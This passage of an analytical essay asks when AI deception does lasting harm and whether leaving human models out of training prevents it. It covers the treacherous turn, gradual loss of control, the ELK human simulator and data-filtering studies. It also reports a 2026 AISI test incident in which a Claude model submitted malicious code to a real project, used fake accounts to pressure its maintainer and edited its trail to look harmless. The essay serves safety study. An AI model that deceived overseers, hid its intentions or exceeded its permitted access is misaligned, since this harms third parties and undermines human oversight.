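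The target also spends part of *T* waiting for evidence, and faster analysis can't shorten that wait. Suppose a target spends 20 of the 30 days waiting for a loss to show, seven tracing its cause and three changing its procedures. If AI cuts the last two steps to a day each, *T* falls only to 22 days, and a deceiver that needs 60 days for its next trick still misleads the target 37% of the time.

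The transit office could discover a design's flaws sooner by having an AI system simulate passengers' journeys on each design before anyone builds the line. The long waits at the outer stops would show up in an afternoon instead of a year. The office would have to supply its own passenger data, because a simulation based on the designer's figures could repeat the designer's errors.

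## Judging whether a short-lived deception could do lasting harm

Simulated journeys could show the transit office a flaw within an afternoon, but this helps only if the office can still change its decision. If it has already sold the land for the only alternative route, the discovery comes too late. The inference about AI concerns lasting deception, but a system that can fool people only once may still do great harm if they act on that deception in a way they can't reverse.

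### Discovery and the point of no return

Let *D* be the time from the start of a deception until the target, or somebody else who can intervene, discovers it. Let *A* be the time they then need to act, and *H* the time until the deception leads to something nobody can undo. The deception does lasting harm if

*H* < *D* + *A*.

A deception that people discover within a day is dangerous if *H* is an hour, while one that lasts ten years may do no permanent damage if people can reverse all its effects. *D* also differs from the exploit lifetime. Reviewers who start asking for the waiting time at each stop no longer fall for the flattering average, but they may never recheck the designs they have already approved.

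Usually nobody knows *D* in advance. Suppose the target has the same chance of discovering the deception each day it lasts, and takes 30 days on average. The chance that the deception survives until *H* is then *e*^(−*H*/30).

| Time until the harm is irreversible | Chance that the target has not discovered the deception |
| --- | --- |
| 1 day | 97% |
| 30 days | 37% |
| 90 days | 5% |
| 1 year | About 1 in 190,000 |

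Adding a 30-day wait to a decision that would otherwise take one day cuts the chance that the deception lasts until the decision from 97% to 36%. The wait helps only if evidence keeps arriving, so the reviewers won't see through the flattering average unless they spend the month running simulations or operating buses.

According to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now reviews a model's alignment (whether it acts as intended) for 24 hours before using it more widely as an agent in its own work. If a fault took 30 days on average to appear, waiting a day would catch it only 3% of the time. If tests during the review cut that average to 12 hours, the review would catch the fault 86% of the time.

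### When one success is enough

A single deception is most dangerous when several of these conditions hold:

- Nobody can reverse the decision, or reversing it costs nearly as much as the mistake itself.
- Few people have to approve it, so one careless approver may be enough.
- The decision takes effect immediately, so there is no time for second thoughts.
- Many copies of a system repeat the same error.

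The danger from copies is easy to miss because the average damage may not change. Suppose inspectors approve a signalling program, and 100 copies of it each run one line in a city that has enough buses to replace one line but not all 100. Each copy has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, so one line fails per day on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in a million. If every copy has the same hidden flaw and the same event sets it off, there is a 1% chance each day that all 100 lines fail together.

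A deceiver has to keep up the deception when the harm builds slowly and the target could stop it at any point. During a long project, evidence has time to appear, and people who must approve the work repeatedly have several chances to look again. If errors can be reversed, discovering the deception early prevents most of the damage. The inference that deceiving wary targets requires tracking what they know is most useful in these cases, because the deceiver's later success depends on what the target has learned.

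### A tunnel and a year of progress reports

Suppose the transit office approves a billion-dollar rail tunnel in the wrong place because of the flattering average. Cancelling costs $10 million before the city signs the contracts, $150 million afterwards, and $600 million once digging is well under way. A reviewer who reruns the forecasts in the first month saves the city almost all the money. If nobody does, the city may not discover the mistake until the first passengers use the finished tunnel six years later.

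The reviewers' false belief lasts six years, but the system had to mislead them only once. Nothing tested the belief between the approval and the opening, so the system didn't need to change its trick or find out what anyone suspected. Fixed exploits do decay, so the same trick is less likely to work on the next tunnel, but that doesn't undo the approval of this one.

Now suppose the tunnel is in the right place, but an AI system that manages the work reports every month that it is on schedule when it has hardly begun. The city spends $10 million a month until it finds out. If each report has a 15% chance of exposing the deception, perhaps because an unpaid contractor complains, the deception has only a 14% chance of lasting through all twelve reports in a year. The city loses about $57 million on average, compared with $120 million if the deception is never exposed that year. If better checks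 double the chance of exposure to 30% per report, the average loss falls to about $33 million.

Each report also has to fit what inspectors have already seen, so the system needs at least a good record of their visits and may need some idea of what they suspect. Always reporting "on schedule" would work only if the city never sent anyone to check.

But a long deception can lead to an irreversible decision early on. Suppose the city demolishes its old rail bridge after the sixth report because it believes the tunnel is almost ready. The system then has to succeed only six times instead of twelve, which it does 38% of the time. A judge should therefore look for the first irreversible decision that relies on the reports, which may come long before the end of the project.

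### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that a single betrayal could do lasting harm. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), also published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines AI systems that have fewer accidents as they become smarter, so people reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more capable system in a sandbox, see only good behaviour, and release it. The AI cooperated while it was weak but pursues its own goals once it is strong, a change Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

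Such an AI waits until *A* is longer than *H*. People may discover the deception within minutes of the turn, but by then they can't do anything about it.

An AI might hide its intentions only briefly before betraying people, but one that plans the betrayal from the beginning might have to hide them for years. This may be easier than it sounds, because testers can't check good behaviour against the facts as they could a false report. The AI could follow a fixed rule of cooperating until it is strong enough to succeed, without tracking what its testers suspect. It would still have to judge its strength correctly, which probably requires predicting how people would resist.

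Bostrom also describes an AI that has no bad plan at first. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, which it does by being helpful and making money. Eventually it works out that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. If it can already overcome any resistance, it doesn't need to deceive anyone. Otherwise, it may hide the idea until it can.

Another of his variants requires much more insight into people. A failing AI might malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers who examine it afterwards, so they trust its successor more. To do this deliberately in a new situation, the AI would have to predict what the engineers would conclude from the malfunction, which is close to tracking their beliefs.

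As Bostrom argues, years of good behaviour need not be evidence of good intentions. How likely an AI is to behave well for years and then turn on people depends on whether it can become strong enough to win before it, or another system like it, tries too early and gets caught. If capability grows in small steps across many systems, some systems should misjudge their strength and get caught, which would warn people.

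### Losing control gradually

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that a surprise attack by one powerful system was probably not how things would go wrong. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he starts by observing that machine learning makes it easier to achieve whatever people can measure. A police force that succeeds by its own measures may reduce complaints instead of crimes. Investors may be surrounded by advisers who give them a false sense of influence.

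Deception could do lasting harm without anyone tracking what the targets believe. Christiano points out that someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour, or can try many kinds of persuasion and keep the ones that work. The gradual failure he describes does need deception to continue, but trial and error keeps producing new deceptions, as natural selection does for cuckoo finches.

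He expects people to notice and correct the early problems for a while. As the economy becomes more complicated, people need to automate the corrections too, and the automated systems are also optimized for something easy to measure. People may never agree that things have gone wrong. *D* becomes very long because the systems have learned to improve the figures that would reveal the problem.

In the second part of Christiano's scenario, some systems learn to seek influence, which they gain at first by being useful. Eventually society depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if many failed together, and a war or natural disaster might set off such a failure. This resembles the signalling program on 100 lines, although Christiano's systems need not be identical copies.

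In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described how people might lose the ability to intervene. Once they have delegated most work to vast numbers of AI workers, they can't reverse the change, because nearly all of those workers would oppose the reversal. In the comparison, *A* grows as people delegate more. They could discover a deception as quickly as before and still be unable to respond.

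Christiano accepts that any precise version of these scenarios is very unlikely. They still count against the idea that short-lived deceptions are harmless, since a society that can no longer recover can suffer permanent damage from a deception that would once have been a minor scandal. The scenarios also allow for early failures that people notice, but Christiano warns that handling small failures well could mean that no medium-sized one occurs to prompt a stronger response.

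### A brief deception of a stranger

An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence of how a brief deception can fail. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations.

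Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports them in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious run, the model offered malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

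Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of the model trying to complete its task. The model had no long relationship with the maintainer to protect and needed only one approval. Apparent support from several people is a general cue that might work on many strangers. However, the model had researched the maintainers, and when somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The incident is therefore weak evidence about what a system without a model of people could do.

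It is also unclear how far the model believed its targets were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated replay of the situation in which Mythos 5 often continued the attack even when it said, in answer to a separate question, that this would harm real people. Several other models did the same. So a mistaken belief that the maintainer was fictional seems an incomplete explanation, though replays can't establish what happened inside the model in July.

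### Whether large harm takes too many steps

The incident supports the common argument that a single deception is unlikely to be decisive, because serious harm usually takes many steps and people can notice any of them. At least three people or teams noticed something in July. The maintainer rejected the code, a member of the public suspected it and opened it only in a secure environment, and the institute's security team saw unusual data leaving its systems. The unsanctioned activity ran from 25 to 28 July, so *D* was no more than a few days. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, so *A* was about an hour.

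The incident also fits Bostrom's story poorly. A model hiding its intentions until nobody could resist would hardly have started with a public attempt that one careful person could stop. But a failed attempt by one model doesn't show that a more capable one would make the same mistake. In the replays, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. Such suspicion needn't involve a plan to betray people later, but it makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

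AISI credits human judgement with preventing the worst outcomes, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. If the maintainer had been busy and accepted the code, people who used the software could have received that code before anyone looked at it again. AISI (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, adds that such behaviour matters more as models carry out longer tasks without supervision.

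Discovery can also take much longer than it did in the July case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier test, in January, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's system. Anthropic identified the incident only in August because its first search had missed the relevant records. The model had been told it was in a simulation, so this is evidence about slow discovery, not deception. If a harm took a month to become irreversible, there would have been plenty of time to intervene in the July case, but the January incident would have been discovered too late.

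The many-steps argument also depends on the steps giving people separate chances to notice. Suppose a harmful plan takes 20 steps, and people have a 10% chance of noticing each one. If the chances are independent, the plan succeeds 12% of the time. Now suppose that half of such plans leave no trace that anyone checks, and people have a 20% chance of noticing each step in the other half. The average chance per step is still 10%, but about 51% of the plans succeed.

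The transit office should therefore count its independent sources of evidence that the tunnel is nearly ready before it demolishes the old bridge. Twelve monthly reports from the same system may count as only one source, and an engineer who walks through the tunnel is another.

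## Deciding what leaving out a model of people would prevent

An engineer who walks through the tunnel can expose a false progress report because what she sees doesn't depend on the system that wrote it. *Thoughts on Human Models* applies the same reasoning to the transit reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant want the reviewers' approval to work as an independent audit, and argue that it becomes less independent if the system can predict what the reviewers will approve.

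### Why approval becomes weaker evidence

A system that knows what looks good to the reviewers can aim for that instead of a good design. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject. The student's marks go up but become a worse guide to what the student knows. A system that knows about transport and nothing about the reviewers can't do this, so if its design looks good, it is more likely to be good.

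Suppose a system can choose from 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good. The reviewers would approve all the good designs and 45 (5%) of the 900 bad ones. If the system predicts the reviewers perfectly and submits only designs they would approve, 100 of its 145 possible submissions (69%) are good. The reviewers approve every submission, so their approval adds no information about which ones are good.

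Now suppose another system has no information about the reviewers but simulates journeys on each design, and 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones pass this test. It submits the designs that pass, 90 good and 90 bad. The reviewers would approve all the good ones but only four or five of the bad ones, so their approval raises the chance that a design is good from 50% to 95%.

This result depends on the simulation and the reviewers making different mistakes. If both rely on the average waiting time, all 45 designs that fool the reviewers may also pass the simulation, in which case only 67% of the approved designs would be good. So a system with no model of people can still spoil the audit by optimising the figure the reviewers check.

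### Selection by rejection

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that the reviewers' own rejections also select for convincing flaws. They think this outer-loop optimisation is weaker because the office reviews far fewer designs than a system could test against a model of the reviewers.

The office rejects about six random designs before it approves one. As in the earlier case of unlimited resubmission, that first approval is bad 31% of the time, the same as for the system that predicted the reviewers perfectly. If the office keeps ordering designs, it rejects about 19 on average before the first bad one passes. Selection by rejection is almost as effective as prediction against reviewers who are this easy to fool, though the rejected designs might put the office on its guard.

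The difference is much larger with careful reviewers. If only one bad design in a million would fool them, an office that reviews 20 bad designs a year would approve one about every 50,000 years. A system that tested ten million bad designs against an accurate model of the reviewers would find about ten that would fool them. So Kumar and Garrabrant are right about the audits that matter most to them, where few flaws can get past the reviewers.

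But engineers fix what the reviewers criticise, which leaves the flaws that the reviewers can't see. Suppose a system produces only bad designs, and the chance of one passing starts at 5% and doubles after each rejection. The chance that one of the first five versions passes is then 92%, compared with 23% if each version's chance had stayed at 5%.

Criticism may also teach the engineers to make better designs. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, an essay about tests for AI systems, shows how to weigh the two effects. As with a spam filter, we multiply the initial odds that a candidate is good by the ratio of good candidates' chance of passing to bad candidates' chance. For the transit designs, this gives odds of 1/9 × 20, or a 69% probability that a design that passes is good. Suppose the reviewers' explanations raise the share of good designs from 10% to 40%, but also raise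 a bad design's chance of passing from 5% to 20%. The odds become 4/6 × 5, or a probability of 77%, so the explanations are worth giving even though they weaken the audit.

According to the essay's discussion, successive attempts also should not be treated as independent, because they usually come from the same people and ideas. An office that has rejected ten versions should therefore expect less of the eleventh.

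### What "close to manipulation" means

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main worry is bugs. A system that predicts people well has what it needs to find the loopholes they overlook, so a mistake in its goals could be more dangerous than the same mistake in a system that models only trains. *Thoughts on Human Models* puts modelling people "very close" to manipulating them in the space of possible designs. This seems too strong for simple models. A program that predicts how many passengers will travel on wet days is a model of people, but no small bug would make it deceive anyone.

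Garrabrant gave a more precise version in 2021, in a discussion with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind. He used "close" to mean that someone who looked inside the system would find the two hard to tell apart, not that one was likely to turn into the other. He thought twenty years of research might make it possible to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system that was thinking about people was helping its overseers or manipulating them. If he is right, a ban on all thinking about people would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

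Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in a system that models people, but he was more optimistic about detecting it. He also argued that how much a system learns about people depends more on its task than on whether people provide the feedback. A system that does physics may learn little about the people who rate its answers, while one that sells things has to learn a lot about customers however its developers train it.

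The transit system falls between the two. The office could give it fixed passenger numbers, but then the system couldn't predict how people would change their journeys when a new line opened. A more practical compromise is to let it model passengers but give it no information about the reviewers. This wouldn't completely prevent it from modeling the reviewers, because they probably judge waiting times much as passengers do.

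Garrabrant's best point was that developers may want to check how a system reached its answer as well as whether the answer is right, and that their comments on its reasoning reveal much more about how they think. Shah accepted this and guessed, with figures he said he had made up, that such feedback might increase the information about people tenfold for a physics system but by only 1% for a marketing system.

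Without that feedback, the system would have to discover how to reason by itself, and might do so in ways that people find strange and hard to check. Garrabrant wasn't sure which risk was greater and wanted research on both approaches. Shah thought human oversight was far more likely to work. Losing oversight matters less for a task like the transit network, where the office can test results with simulations and real buses, than for a task whose results nobody can check.

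### The human simulator

A model of people can also lead a system to give false answers that nobody intended. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors. For each possible plan, the system predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system follows a plan whose video looks good. If a plan tampers with the camera, its video could look perfect while a thief takes the diamond.

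To predict that video, the system must contain the information that something has happened to the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", a part that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers could train it on simple cases in which people know the right answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- **A direct translator** takes the system's own information about the diamond and puts it into words.
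- **A human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

The human simulator and the translator give the same answers whenever people are right, so training cases that people answered correctly can't distinguish them. If people got ten of 1,000 training answers wrong, the human simulator does better, because it can match all 1,000 while the translator matches 990.

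If a reviewer in the transit office asked whether any stop has very long waits, the translator would say yes. The simulator would work out what a reviewer would conclude from the flattering average, and say no. The simulator represents what people would believe and could use this in new situations, so it comes close to belief tracking, although nobody gave it the aim of deceiving anyone.

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had considered preventing this by hiding information about people. If a system knows too little to predict what a person would say, answering honestly may be easier for it to learn. He doubted the information would stay hidden, because anything people make reveals something about how they think. The system may be able to work out how people understand the world from the training answers alone. He also disliked relying on a secret that an increasingly capable system might discover,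 and preferred methods that would work even if the system knew people well.

### Whether a system could rebuild the missing model

A system can learn about people from data they produce, even if the data doesn't describe them. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small network to predict the next character in records of 16 million online chess games, which included the moves but not the players' ratings. He then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the network's internal activity whether a player was weak or strong. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

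The network also used this information. When Karvonen subtracted the pattern associated with high skill, the network's win rate against a weak chess program fell from 69.6% to 11.9%. Knowing how good a player is helps to predict the next move, so the network learned to estimate skill even though that wasn't a goal of its training. A system trained on past transit plans might similarly learn what the planners who approved them liked.

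Feedback can teach a system even more. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a simulated recommender that learned to find out a user's political preferences, make them more extreme, and then satisfy them. It did the same with simulated users it had not been trained on. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), a language model learned to behave harmfully with the 2% of users who would reward this, and normally with everyone else. Language models have already learned a lot about people before such training, so the recommender is better evidence that feedback alone can be enough, although its users were much simpler than real people.

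Scattered hints may also be enough for a system that already knows related facts. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that a language model further trained only on distances between an unnamed city and other cities could say that the city was Paris, because it had learned geography earlier. A system that knew nothing about people would have less to connect the hints to.

### What filtered training data can achieve

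Developers can try to remove a subject from a model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models without documents related to biological threats. Filtering removed between 8 and 9% of the main training documents and didn't noticeably harm other abilities. The models still did poorly on the subject after further training on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about it, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood.

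However, the filtered models could use the missing facts when the prompt supplied them. A transit system that had never learned about reviewers could likewise use the office's checklist if the task description included it. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as toxicity. Knowledge of people seems closer to the second case, because almost every story, review and email contains some.

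Later work also finds limits to data filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that models can learn from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents. *DETER* (2026) reports that a model can keep learning a topic despite careful filtering, and that actively suppressing the topic during training makes the topic harder to teach the model later. Even when filtering works, further training can undo it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a model trained without viral data was worse at predicting the results of laboratory tests on viral proteins, but further training on the withheld data left no measurable gap.

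These experiments removed knowledge of biology or medicine, so they are only indirect evidence about removing knowledge of people. They suggest that a system can stay ignorant despite a good deal of tampering, but not when its task supplies the missing information.

The proposal hardly applies to today's leading AI systems. Developers begin by training them to imitate human language, reasoning and behaviour, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. Leaving out a model of people is more realistic for a narrow system, such as one that learns Go by playing against itself. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training more general systems in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video.

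An office that buys such a system could check for a rebuilt model of the reviewers by using a probe like Karvonen's to test whether the system's internal activity predicts their decisions. The office should compare designs of equal quality, because if reviewers tend to approve good designs, information about transport alone would also predict approval.

The table assumes that the system starts without a model of people and doesn't rebuild one.

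| Type of deception | Would leaving out a model of people prevent it? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed trick, such as the flattering average | No | The trick works without predicting anyone |
| Flaws that survive rejection and debugging | No, but very careful reviewers make them rare | The reviewers' decisions do the selecting |
| A new trick after each failure | No | A simple rule for switching tricks is enough |
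| Convincing errors learned from approval ratings | Yes, if developers also leave out the ratings | Training on ratings teaches a system what people approve |
| Messages tailored to one person | Mostly | A match could still occur by chance |
| Answers from a human simulator | Yes | It has to predict what people would believe |
| Lies that fit what a target has just learned, in a new situation | Mostly | Without a prediction of the target's response, only luck or repeated attempts could produce the fit |
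| A single deception that leads to irreversible harm | Only if that deception needs a prediction of people | One fixed trick may be enough |
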